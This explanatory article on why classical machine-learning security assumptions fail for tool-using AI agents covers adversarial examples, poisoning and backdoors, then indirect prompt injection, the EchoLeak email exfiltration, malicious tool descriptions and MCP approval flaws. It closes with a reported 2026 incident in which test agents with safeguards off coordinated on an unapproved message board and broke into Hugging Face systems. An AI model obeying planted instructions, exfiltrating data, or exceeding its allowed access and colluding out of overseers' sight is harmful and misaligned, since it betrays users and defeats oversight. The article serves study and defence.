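# Which assumptions of classical machine-learning security fail for AI agents

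## What did machine-learning security assume before language-model agents?

Machine-learning security, or adversarial machine learning, studies how people attack systems that learn from data and how designers can defend them. Huang, Joseph and colleagues, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, describe it as the study of effective learning techniques "against an adversarial opponent". Most of the early work concerned classifiers, which sort an input into one of a few classes, such as spam or legitimate email. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, date the field to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen word changes could get a spam message past a simple filter and leave it readable. Interest grew sharply about ten years later, after researchers showed that deep neural networks misclassify images with changes almost too small for people to see.

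Developers have since built language models into AI agents, which are programs that let the model choose tools, use them and plan its next step from what they return. A tool is a function that reads or changes something outside the model, such as a shell, a mailbox or a payment service. People who secure agents took much of their vocabulary and many of their tests from work on classifiers, along with a number of mostly unstated assumptions. Checking which assumptions still hold requires writing them down first. The founding papers are often more careful about them than later practice is.

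### What a threat model states

A threat model describes what a defender wants to protect, who might attack it, and what the attacker wants, knows and can do. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) starts from ordinary computer security, which protects assets from attackers, and defines two goals for a classifier that protects them. Integrity means that attackers do not reach the assets, and availability means that attackers do not disrupt normal work. For a spam filter, a missed spam message violates integrity, and a legitimate message in the spam folder violates availability.

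Researchers usually describe an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) explains why a defence must specify all three. An unqualified claim that a model is "robust" is either impossible to refute or trivially false, because an attacker without limits could rewrite the model's parameters. An experiment can refute a more specific claim, such as robustness to changes of at most 1.5 under a particular measure of distance. An attack designed around a different measure may show that the defence has little practical use, but it does not refute the claim.

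Even against the same classifier, some attackers want any error, while others need a specific one. A malware author, for example, wants the detector to pass a malicious program as harmless and gains nothing from the opposite mistake.

Biggio and Roli describe an attacker's knowledge in terms of the training data, the features the model reads, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. A white-box attacker knows all of these, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and look at the outputs. A gray-box attacker typically knows the features and the kind of algorithm but has neither the data nor the parameters. Such an attacker can collect similar data, train a stand-in model and develop an attack on it, which often works on the real target too. Biggio and Roli are sceptical of the phrase "zero knowledge" for black-box attacks, because even a black-box attacker knows that an image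 classifier's features are pixels and, if it classifies animals, roughly which pictures its makers used.

Defenders should assume the better-informed attacker, because a defence that withstands a white-box attacker also withstands a black-box one, but the reverse is not necessarily true. Carlini and colleagues adopt Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which assumes that the attacker knows how the defence works and that only a small, replaceable item, such as a key, stays secret.

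Capability covers what the attacker can change and by how much. It separates most of the known attacks from one another.

### Four families of attack

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input so that an already trained model gives a wrong output. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. Spammers did this by hand, misspelling words that filters associate with spam and adding words common in legitimate email. With images, the attacker can use an algorithm to find the alteration. Biggio and Roli report an experiment on the vision system of the iCub humanoid robot, which had learned to recognise 28 kinds of household object. Adding a faint pattern of noise to a picture of a laundry detergent made the system label it a cup.

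Poisoning happens earlier, while the model learns. Barreno and colleagues tested it on SpamBayes, a filter that scores each word by how often it has appeared in spam and combines the scores. Their attacker sends messages stuffed with ordinary words. The recipient correctly marks them as spam, and after the next round of training the filter treats ordinary words as signs of spam. In the experiment, attack messages made up 1% of each training inbox, or about ten messages in an inbox of about 1,000. An attack with 90,000 common words from Usenet, an old network of discussion groups, reduced the share of legitimate mail the filter classified correctly from 97% to 47%.

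They also tried a defence that trains the filter with and without each new message and discards any message that makes the results clearly worse. It discarded every word-list message and brought correct classification of legitimate mail back to 95%. It was much less effective against an attacker who wanted to block a single future email, catching only a quarter of the attack messages even when the attacker had guessed every word of that email. This was probably because the damage was so narrow that it rarely appeared in the messages used for checking.

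In one variant of poisoning, an attacker plants a backdoor in a model, publishes the model, and waits for others to build on it. The model works normally unless an input contains the attacker's trigger. In the standard example, the model classifies a stop sign carrying the trigger as a speed-limit sign.

In model extraction, an attacker tries to copy a model by querying it. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, trained models in their own accounts at commercial services and tried to rebuild them from queries alone. For logistic regression, a simple and very common classifier, this takes only school algebra. The service returns a confidence value, 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + β)), where x is the input, w is a list of weights, one per feature, and β is a constant. Inverting this function gives the value of w·x + β, so each query yields one linear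 equation in the unknown w and β. A model with d features has d + 1 unknowns, and d + 1 queries recover them all with high probability. Against a model for handwritten digits on Amazon's service, the attack took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and the copy agreed with the original on every input tested. Hiding the confidence values made the attack up to a hundred times slower but did not stop it. An attacker may save on query fees by using the copy, and can also use it to prepare other attacks. For example, someone with a copy of a spam filter can test messages on it until one gets through.

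Privacy attacks try to learn about the people in the training data. In membership inference, the attacker has a record, such as a patient's file, and wants to know whether the model was trained on it. If the model was trained only on patients with one disease, finding that it was reveals the diagnosis. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) carried out this attack with only black-box access, using the fact that models often respond differently to records they were trained on. They built "shadow" models that imitate the target. Because they knew which records each shadow model had been trained on, they could train a classifier to tell the two kinds of response apart. Against models trained on shopping records, the attack had a median accuracy of 94% on Google's service and 74% on Amazon's. Against models trained on hospital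 discharge records, its accuracy exceeded 70%.

### How the early frameworks ordered these attacks

The taxonomy of Barreno and colleagues classifies attacks along three axes. Influence separates causative attacks, which change the training data, from exploratory ones, which do not. Security violation separates attacks on integrity from attacks on availability. Specificity runs from targeted attacks, aimed at one particular input, to indiscriminate ones. This gives eight classes, and the Usenet attack is a causative, indiscriminate attack on availability. Their example of a causative attack on integrity is a spammer who plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" and first sends an innocent message, "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that only checks which words occur cannot tell the two apart, so it learns from the innocent message to let the advertisement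 through.

They also model security as a game. The defender chooses a learning procedure, and the attacker chooses how to generate the data the model will classify and, in a causative attack, some of the training data. Each classification then incurs a loss, and the total measures how well each side did. The game normally has one round, but it can repeat, with both players drawing on earlier rounds.

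Biggio and Roli kept most of this scheme, but made the attacker's knowledge an explicit part of it and added privacy as a kind of violation. They summarize the common attacks in a small table.

| Attacker controls | Integrity | Availability | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test data | Evasion | (none) | Model extraction, reconstruction of private data |
| Training data | Poisoning that prepares specific later errors, including backdoors | Poisoning that raises the error rate generally | (none) |

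The cell under availability is empty, although Barreno and colleagues do give an example of an availability attack. A spammer forges the victim's address as the sender of a huge mailing, and the victim's inbox fills up with bounced messages and angry replies. This is a real attack on someone's email, but it fits poorly in a scheme built around misclassification because no classifier makes a mistake.

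*Wild Patterns* also gives attacks a common mathematical form, in which the attacker has an objective and picks the permitted change that scores highest on it. For evasion, the objective is the model's confidence in a wrong class minus its confidence in the right one. Poisoning involves two nested optimization problems, because the attacker has to choose the data that will do the most damage after the defender has trained on it. Biggio and Roli recommend plotting accuracy against the strength of the attack instead of reporting it at one point, since the classifier that does better without an attacker may do worse as soon as there is one. Official taxonomies have followed the same general lines. Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu note in *Securing AI Systems* (2025) that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sorts attacks by type of AI system and then by the attacker's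 objective.

### The standard formula, with numbers

For evasion, one version of this optimisation problem became the standard. Write x for the input, y for its correct label, θ for the model's parameters and L for the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker adds a change δ to the input and solves:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The bars ‖·‖ stand for a measure of size, and ε is the perturbation budget, the limit on how far the attacker may change the input. The most common measure for images is the largest change to any single pixel. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives 8/255 as a typical budget, which lets each pixel move by at most eight levels in an image with 256 levels of brightness. The limit is a proxy for keeping the image's meaning the same. A change this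 small should not turn a picture of a cat into a picture of anything else, so if the model's answer changes, the model is wrong.

A toy example shows what the attacker does. Take a classifier that reads four pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, and computes the score

s = 2x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ − 2x₄ − 1

The classifier outputs "7" if the score is positive and "3" if it is negative. The image (0.60, 0.40, 0.50, 0.50) shows a 7, and its score is 1.2 − 0.4 + 1.5 − 1.0 − 1 = 0.3, so the output is correct. Suppose an attacker can change each pixel by at most ε = 0.05. To lower the score as much as possible, the attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.05 and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount.

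| Pixel | Weight | Original | Altered | Effect on score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.55 | −0.10 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.40 | 0.45 | −0.05 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.45 | −0.15 |
| 4 | −2 | 0.50 | 0.55 | −0.10 |

The score falls by 0.40 to −0.1, and the classifier outputs "3". The usual loss for such a model, which is ln(1 + e^−s) for an image of a 7, rises from about 0.55 to 0.74. No permitted change lowers the score further, because every pixel has already moved as far as allowed in the direction that lowers it. In general, the largest possible shift in the score is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, here 0.05 × 8 = 0.40.

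The same sum also shows which budgets are too small for any attack to work. The score starts 0.3 above zero, and 0.3 / 8 = 0.0375, so no attacker with a budget below 0.0375 can change the answer for this image, whatever method they use. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) presents a training method based on the formula. The attack is an inner maximisation that finds the worst-case loss on each input, and the defence is an outer minimisation that chooses the parameters θ to make the average of those losses over the data as small as possible. If the worst-case loss on an input is small enough, no attack within the budget can succeed on that input.

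The toy example also shows why small changes can have a large effect. With a thousand pixels of the same average weight, a budget of 0.001 would move the score by 2. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* and tested it on a logistic regression that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on normal images and 99% on images altered with ε = 0.25, on pixel values between 0 and 1. People can still read digits altered this much.

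Deep networks have no such exact solution. Attackers use the slope of the loss to estimate which way to move each pixel, take a small step, and repeat, staying within the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues believed that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason as the toy model, because they behave almost linearly near any input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) cast doubt on that explanation by finding that adversarial images lie across many of a network's linear pieces, not within one. The toy model still reliably describes what the attacker optimises, but it is a much less reliable explanation of why real networks fail.

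Stating the problem clearly did not lead to a solution. Mądry and colleagues' networks stayed more than 89% accurate on handwritten digits under the strongest attacks the researchers tried, but only 46% accurate on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs. In 2025 Rando and colleagues still described robustness to such bounded changes as largely unsolved. Carlini and colleagues call this threat model "highly limited" but defend working on it because a model that fails here will almost certainly also fail against realistic attackers.

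### How an agent runs

A classifier computes one output from one input, whereas an agent runs in a loop. Suppose a user asks an office assistant to move Thursday's meeting and tell the other participants. The program around the model first assembles the context, which is all the text the model reads before its next step: the developer's instructions, the user's request, any stored memory and the outputs of earlier tool calls. The model then produces either a final answer or a request to call a tool, in this case to open the calendar. The program executes the call, usually with the user's permissions, and appends the result to the context. The model reads the longer context and again produces an answer or a tool call. In later steps, it might look for a free hour, change the calendar entry and write an email to the participants. The loop ends when the model gives an answer without a tool call,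 or when the program reaches a limit on steps or cost.

Each pass through this loop still maps an input to an output, so the formula above could in principle describe an attack on a single pass. But by the third or fourth pass, much of the input is text the user didn't type, and some outputs have already changed a calendar or sent an email.

### Six defaults

Security research on classifiers settled on a set of default assumptions, which together make up the classical threat model. These defaults reflect how researchers usually applied the method of stating an attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. The method itself does not require the attacker to be an outsider, the asset to be a model, or the attacker's changes to an input to be bounded by some ε. Early papers depart from several of the defaults when a case calls for it.

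1. The input channel is fixed. The designer knows in advance what counts as the input, whether one email or one image, and Rando and colleagues recall the inputs of that period as discrete, bounded units. Carlini and colleagues point out a further assumption, "often implicit", that the attacker can set the model's input features directly, and they doubt it for malware and for language.

2. The attacker is clearly outside the system. In the game of Barreno and colleagues one player picks the learning procedure, the other supplies hostile data, and whatever one loses the other gains. They adopt the opposed interests for ease of exposition and state that their arguments extend to other costs.

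3. The model is the victim. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, a paper from 2006, warned that the learning algorithm can itself be a target, and the four families of attack all make a model err or give something away. Yet the 2010 framework puts the assets behind the classifier, in the computers and inboxes it guards.

4. Harm is visible in one input and its output. A tester compares the model's label with the correct one and counts the errors. Even in poisoning, where the cause lies weeks back, the damage appears as a number of misclassified messages. The repeated game is the exception, and it remained a variant.

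5. A budget limits the attacker. For evasion this is ε, for poisoning the share of the training data, for extraction the number of queries. Smallness is not always the right limit: a malware author may change a program beyond recognition provided it still does its damage, and Biggio and Roli accordingly allow any set of permitted changes, defined to suit the application.

6. An attacker is always present. Carlini and colleagues do recommend adversarial testing where no enemy exists, because a system that fails once in a billion cases would survive a million random trials with a probability of more than 99.9%. Their test still works by imagining someone who searches for the failure. Harm that nobody intended usually went to a neighbouring field under the name of safety, a division that Tallam (2025), in *Security-First AI*, still draws.

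## Where can an attacker's input enter a tool-using agent?

A spam filter's input is one email, but an agent's context grows with every tool call. In the terms of *RAISED* (2026), a paper on training agents to resist planted instructions, the context before turn t is:

c_t = (p, m, u, a₁, o₁, …, a_{t−1}, o_{t−1})

Here p is the developer's instructions, m the menu of available tools and u the user's request. Each a is an action the agent took, and the o after it is the observation, the text the tool returned. W_t is the set of people who wrote some part of c_t. It can grow over time, but it can shrink only if the program drops old text. Who joins W_t depends on which tools the agent decides to call as it works.

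### Counting the writers

Suppose a user asks an office assistant to summarise the morning's email. The assistant reads mail through a tool made by an outside company. The numbers below are invented but plausible for an ordinary inbox.

| Before pass | Text added to the context | New writers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Developer's instructions, tool descriptions, user's request | Developer, tool maker, user | 3 |
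| 2 | Names and subject lines of 12 unread messages | 9 senders | 12 |
| 3 | Full text of the messages, two of which quote older replies | 4 people quoted | 16 |
| 4 | A shared agenda that one message asks the reader to check | 6 editors, 2 of them already counted | 20 |

By the fourth pass, the context contains text from twenty people, only three of whom were known when the task began. The nine senders are the people who wrote that morning. Anyone who knows the address could have been one of them, so no list of writers made in advance would be complete. If the assistant also keeps a memory, the people whose text it saved in earlier sessions belong on the list too.

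A spam filter also reads mail from strangers, but it judges one message at a time, so a hostile message can normally change only its own label. The assistant's context holds text from all twenty people together, and any of it can affect what the assistant does with the rest. The senders can also influence what the assistant reads next. For example, it opened the agenda only because a message mentioned it.

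### Indirect prompt injection

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which someone other than the user places instructions in content that the model will later read. Early work on attacking language models had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. The paper demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat, on code-completion engines and on GPT-4 test applications built for the study. Bing Chat could read the web page a user had open, and text on the page influenced its behaviour even when the user could not see that text.

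An attacker can plant instructions on a website or in a code repository, where a search will find them, or send them directly by email. Users can also paste them into a chat when copying text from a hostile page. A short instruction can make the model fetch a longer one from elsewhere, so the attacker needs very little space at the point of entry.

The attacks described in the previous section mostly required queries, stand-in models or the slope of a loss function. Greshake and colleagues point out that their attack needs little technical skill and almost no knowledge of the model. Their individual examples show that the attack works on real products, but not how often it works.

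### Why the model reads instructions and data together

Older software has a similar problem, but there it has a good solution. Many websites build database commands in a language called SQL. If a site pastes a visitor's text straight into a command, an attacker can type SQL that the database will execute. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which pass the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never interprets the text as a command.

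David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why this solution does not work for language models. A language model receives one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one, with no separate place for commands. If a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV, and the CV contains hidden text asking for approval, both requests reach the model in the same form. Developers can make attacks harder by marking the data and training the model to give it less weight. But the marks are also part of the input, and David C thinks it quite possible that no one will ever fully prevent prompt injection.

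*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) turns the argument into an impossibility proof. It covers models that convert instructions and data into numbers in the same way and have no enforced separation between them. Such a model cannot reliably identify where a piece of text came from. Untrusted text also enters the computation that determines the model's behaviour, and no finite amount of training can cover the endless ways of phrasing one request. The proof rules out perfect prevention in these models, but it doesn't estimate how often attacks will succeed, and it doesn't cover models built differently.

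*ASIDE* (2025) tries such a design. An ordinary model represents a token by the same list of numbers whether the token belongs to an instruction or to data. ASIDE rotates the lists for data tokens, so the same word is represented differently in each role. Models built this way separated instructions from data better in tests, even without special safety training. The separation is still not guaranteed, and someone has to decide which tokens count as data.

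That decision is hard for an agent even in principle, because it should follow some of the instructions in its data. *RAISED* argues against ignoring every instruction in tool outputs, using the example of a website that requires the agent to enter a code sent to the user's inbox. A coding agent has to follow a library's installation guide. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) observes that users often give agents incomplete instructions and expect them to find the rest while they work. An agent that refused all guidance from its sources would resist many attacks but could not do much of its job.

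Defenders have therefore tried to separate helpful instructions from hostile ones. *AgentWatcher* (2026) presents a monitor that does this with written rules. Under one rule, if the user asked the agent to read an email from Alice, instructions identified as coming from Alice's email do not count as an injection. This is sensible for most of Alice's mail, but it makes the defence depend on Alice having really sent the email and not having pasted in someone else's text.

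Some hostile text contains no instructions. *Standing, Not Truth* (2026) considers an agent that chooses software for a user and reads a false statement about a competing product. The agent processes the statement as data, as intended, and picks the wrong product. A filter that removes commands would not prevent this, because the statement contains none. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) likewise argues that "instructions hidden in data" is too narrow a description of the problem. Detectors scored between 0.43 and 0.59, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, on attacks that misrepresented the situation and avoided the usual vocabulary of injection.

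### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, found a way to extract confidential data from Microsoft 365 Copilot with a single email. Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mail, files and chats and adding the relevant passages to the model's context. Outsiders who cannot use Copilot can therefore still get text into that context by emailing an employee.

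*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes an attack on Microsoft's Copilot that entered through an email. Microsoft ran a classifier that looked for prompt injections in incoming content. The email never mentioned AI and its instructions seemed to be addressed to the human recipient, and the classifier let it through. This step is a familiar kind of evasion attack on a classifier. The email also covered many workplace topics so that Copilot's search would retrieve it for many different questions.

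The rest of the attack happened when the employee asked Copilot an ordinary question. The search put the outsider's email and internal documents in the same context. Following the email's instructions, the model put the most sensitive information it could find into the web address of an image and included the image in its answer. Copilot normally removed outside links but missed links written this way. The employee's browser then requested the image automatically, which sent the data out without the employee clicking on anything. The browser would have refused to contact an unknown site, so the attackers routed the request through a Microsoft Teams service that it was allowed to contact.

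Researchers demonstrated the EchoLeak attack on a widely used product. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that Microsoft deployed a fix in May 2025 and published the flaw in June, and that there was no evidence anyone had exploited it outside the research. Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected.

Accounts differ on whether organisations using Copilot could have protected themselves. Ravia knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented the attack, while Aim Labs' *EchoLeak M365 Copilot Vulnerability*, a Q&A on the company's website, says organisations could configure Copilot to ignore external email. That setting would restore something close to a fixed channel, but it would also stop Copilot from answering questions about emails from customers or suppliers.

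### Tool outputs and tool descriptions

An attacker's input can enter an agent through email and web pages, which other people write. It can also enter through business tools, even though their output looks more trustworthy. A customer database contains text that customers typed, and a ticketing system contains complaints from anyone who filed one. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of how attackers can reach an agent, also includes attackers who take over a service the agent relies on and send instructions through what appears to be a legitimate channel.

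*RAISED* treats these outputs as the only part of the context that comes from outside the agent's trust boundary. That holds only if the developer can vouch for everything in the agent's list of tools. Each tool has a name, a description and a list of parameters, all of which the model reads to decide which tool to call. An outside company that supplies a tool also writes this text, which is in the context before the agent has done anything. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 98 sources and identified 284 distinct attacks on agents, the largest group of which targeted tools and their interfaces.

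In the simplest version, the attacker puts an instruction in the tool's description. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) describes a demonstration by the company Invariant Labs, in which the description of a tool for fetching user data looked like documentation but included an instruction to first read a file of cloud credentials and pass the contents to the tool.

Attackers can do without the instruction. Mo, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Attractive Metadata Attack*, only made a malicious tool sound appealing. A language model wrote several versions of the tool's name, description and parameters, and the researchers measured p, the share of test requests for which an agent picked each version. They ranked the versions by

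v = p + λ(p − p₀)

where p₀ is the same share for the version from which the new one was derived, and λ sets how much improvement counts. The best versions became the starting point for the next round. This is the attacker's optimisation problem from the previous section, with a different set of permitted changes. There is no ε, because a tool description has no original that it must resemble. It only has to be a valid description. Words such as "comprehensive" turned out to be particularly attractive.

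The tools were tested in ten simulated workplaces, from finance to healthcare. Each agent had an invented person's details, which its instructions marked as confidential, and the malicious tool had parameters for those details. An attack succeeded when the agent called the tool.

| Model | Attractive tool, attacker knows the task and tools | Attractive tool, attacker does not | Injected instruction |
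|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 27B | 95.6% | 83.1% | 85.4% |
| LLaMA-3.3 70B | 94.8% | 76.6% | 75.8% |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | 94.5% | 39.0% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 81.4% | 23.1% | 89.0% |

The study's main reported success rate, 81% to 95%, is for an attacker who knows the agent's task and tools. Without that knowledge, the same method succeeded 23% to 83% of the time. Rewriting the user's request to filter out injected content lowered the informed attacker's success rate by about five percentage points at most. Adding a warning about suspicious tools to the agent's instructions lowered the uninformed attacker's success rate by roughly 6 to 22 points. All four models tested date from 2024 or early 2025, so these percentages are a poor guide to current agents. Tool descriptions are harder to remove as an entry point, because they exist to influence which tool the agent picks.

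In *Les Dissonances*, presented at the NDSS security symposium in 2026, Li, Cui and colleagues studied how a malicious tool can attach itself to a legitimate one. In one example, a real tool for finding financial news required a company's stock symbol, so they added a tool for converting company names into symbols. The agent called the added tool first, even though the underlying model already knew the symbols. A malicious tool in that position sees what the user is looking for and can change the request before the news tool receives it. Other malicious tools can be presented as ways to check a result or handle an error, so that they run after the legitimate tool and can alter its output.

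Li and colleagues automated the attack and ran it against 66 real tools from LangChain and Llama-Index, two popular libraries for building agents. They inserted a malicious tool next to 75% of them, and could collect information in 72% of those cases and corrupt it in 68%. These figures count vulnerable tools and assume the developer has already installed the malicious one. The researchers consider this realistic because developers often import tools in bundles and some repositories accept submissions without review.

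Reviewing tool descriptions would offer limited protection. Some libraries let a tool load its description from a server when the agent starts, so a reviewer may approve harmless text and the agent may then load different text. Emphatic wording is also an unreliable warning sign, because popular, legitimate tools use phrases such as "ALWAYS USE THIS".

### Components that change after approval

Tools often come as part of a component, which is third-party software or text that extends an agent. Many components use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. Users typically approve a component once, when they install it, and that approval is useful only if the component doesn't change afterward.

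In the code editor Cursor, an attacker's input could enter through a project file listing MCP components, each with a name and a command for the editor to run on the developer's computer. Cursor asked the developer to approve a component the first time, but Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) found in *CVE-2025-54136* that it tied the approval only to the component's name. A colleague with access to the shared project could add a harmless command, wait for approval and replace the command with a malicious one, which Cursor would run every time the developer opened the project.

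Cursor fixed the flaw in version 1.3, released in July 2025, by asking for approval again after any change to the file, even an added space. According to the official vulnerability record, MITRE's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025), the attacker needs permission to change the project or a file on the victim's machine. The record lists no known exploitation as of August 2025. The editor itself runs the command, so even a perfectly robust language model would not have prevented the attack. The fix covers only changes to the file, and a component that fetches its tool descriptions from a server can change them without changing the file.

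### Files and messages from other agents

Coding agents read project files much as the office assistant reads mail, and a large project may have hundreds of contributors. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which an instruction hidden in a code file led the agent to read secret keys from another file and send them out with a simple network command. Claude Code required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown addresses, but its developers had listed this one as safe.

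Other agents can pass on an attacker's text even if no one has attacked them directly. Suppose a research agent summarises a web page for a second agent, which can make payments. If an instruction planted in the page survives in the summary, the second agent receives it as a message from the research agent, with no sign that it came from the page's author. Dehghantanha lists open message channels and weak authentication among the usual conditions for attacks between agents. Better authentication would identify the agent that sent the message, but not the source of the text in it. Evidence on attacks between agents is still limited. Of the 98 sources that Truong-Le and colleagues reviewed, only four came from their search for such attacks.

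## Who counts as the attacker when an agent acts for several parties?

An agent usually works among more parties than the two players in Barreno and colleagues' game, and most of these parties share some goals. For example, an online shop might buy a customer-service agent from a software firm. The agent can look up orders, read product pages and issue refunds.

| Party | In the shop | What the party contributes | How it could act against another party |
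|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The software firm | The program and its basic instructions | Secretly keeps copies of customers' chats |
| Deploying company | The shop | Order records, refund rules, the money for refunds | Gives customers' addresses to advertisers without their consent |
| User | A customer | Requests | Claims a refund that the rules do not allow |
| Content author | A seller who writes product pages | Text the agent reads | Hides an instruction in a page |
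| Component supplier | The maker of a parcel-tracking tool | The tool and its description | Changes the tool after the shop has approved it |
| Other agent | The courier's delivery agent | Delivery reports | Passes on a false report |
| Model | The language model inside the agent | The choice of each action | Breaks the refund rules to close cases faster |

Security researchers disagree about whether the model belongs on this list. A simpler problem is that each person or company on it can be an attacker in one case and a defender in another.

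### One customer, four requests

A customer can be a client, an attacker and a victim in one conversation with a shop's agent. Suppose she ordered two lamps and one arrived cracked. She sends a photograph and asks for a refund, which the shop's rules allow, so the shop wants the agent to help her. She then attacks the shop by asking for a refund on the intact lamp and falsely claiming that a manager approved it. A minute later she asks for a better lamp, and the agent opens a product page where a seller has hidden an instruction to send him her address, which is an attack on her.

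The customer had the same access for both refund requests, through the same account and chat window, and the requests look much alike. They differ in whether the lamp broke and whether a manager approved the refund, and the agent cannot tell either from her message alone. An honest customer who had mixed up two conversations could send the same message. The shop therefore gains little by sorting people into clients and attackers when a chat begins. It has to check each refund against records that the customer cannot create or change.

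When an agent acts for several parties, a party is an attacker if it tries to make the agent use a resource in a way that the resource's owner has not allowed. Who counts as the attacker can change with every step, because each step may involve a resource with a different owner. If the shop has the agent give customers' addresses to advertisers without the customers' consent, the shop is the attacker, even though it runs the agent.

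A common alternative is to rank the parties. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, gives the typical order as

developer ≻ operator ≻ user ≻ environment

where ≻ means that the instructions of the party on the left win in a conflict. The operator is the deploying company, and the environment is whatever the agent reads through its tools. This order deals well with the false claim about the manager, because the shop's refund rules outrank the customer, and with the seller's hidden instruction. It gives the wrong answer about the advertisers, because the shop outranks the customer there too. The order settles whose instructions count and leaves out who owns what.

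### How surveys sort attackers

Recent surveys of attacks on agents classify attackers differently. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, classify them by the access they have during the attack, regardless of what they needed to prepare it. Dehghantanha classifies them by role, and Chu describes them by position, knowledge, goal and persistence (whether the attack ends after one interaction or continues over many sessions).

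| Survey | Classes of attacker | Where the dishonest customer goes | Who has no clear place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | External, user-level, internal | User-level | Other agents, the model |
| Chu | By position: external, semi-trusted principal, supply chain | Semi-trusted principal | A dishonest developer or deploying company, the model |
| Dehghantanha | External attacker, content provider, supply-chain attacker, insider or developer, compromised service | External attacker | The deploying company, other agents, the model |

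Sorting by access keeps the lamp customer in one class throughout, since she can type into the chat at every step. The class reflects what she could do, whether or not she does it. Memory makes access harder to classify. Kim and colleagues attribute memory poisoning, in which someone plants false or hostile entries in an agent's memory, to internal attackers, whose attacks they consider the most severe and the least practical. But MINJA, an attack that Chu reviews, planted such entries through ordinary queries alone, with a success rate of 98.2%, so a user can do what an insider could without having an insider's access.

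Chu's survey lists six kinds of actor, including developers, operators and peer agents, and warns that a defence is unsound if it assumes that all six are honest. Yet in its scheme an attacker can only be an outsider, a user with limited access, or someone who tampers with the supply chain. None of these describes a shop that misuses the agent it operates.

Dehghantanha's roles are closer to how a company would list its security concerns. The customer is among the attackers with "no special access", along with anyone who can send the agent a prompt or a link. The insider class includes people who make honest mistakes, and the survey mostly covers unintentional weaknesses there. Including these people helps in planning defences, but it means the list of adversaries contains people who intend no harm.

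All three surveys cover attackers who tamper with a model, for example by planting a backdoor, but none lists the model itself as an attacker. Chu comes closest, with a class of attack called drift, in which harmful behaviour builds up over many sessions although nobody has planted anything. The survey's four dimensions describe an adversary, and drift has none. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026), which catalogues agent incidents, avoids this problem by allowing "none" as a label for the attacker. Its other labels are content author, component supplier, interlocutor (a person or agent in conversation with the agent) and owner.

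### The Hugging Face incident

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which runs a widely used platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of its production systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports more than 17,000 recorded events. The agents reached a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials. The company found no tampering with public models or datasets, and it informed law enforcement. The disclosure refers to an "attacker" but leaves open whether the attacker used a commercial model whose safeguards had been bypassed or an open model without any.

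Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents had come from its own tests. It had been running GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal research model on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a given program and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the most the models could do. In a later technical report, OpenAI wrote that Hugging Face was compromised on 11–13 July and that OpenAI discovered suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July.

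Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the agents for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them used an unapproved message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files there in five days. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The internal research model accounted for about 95% of the agents involved.

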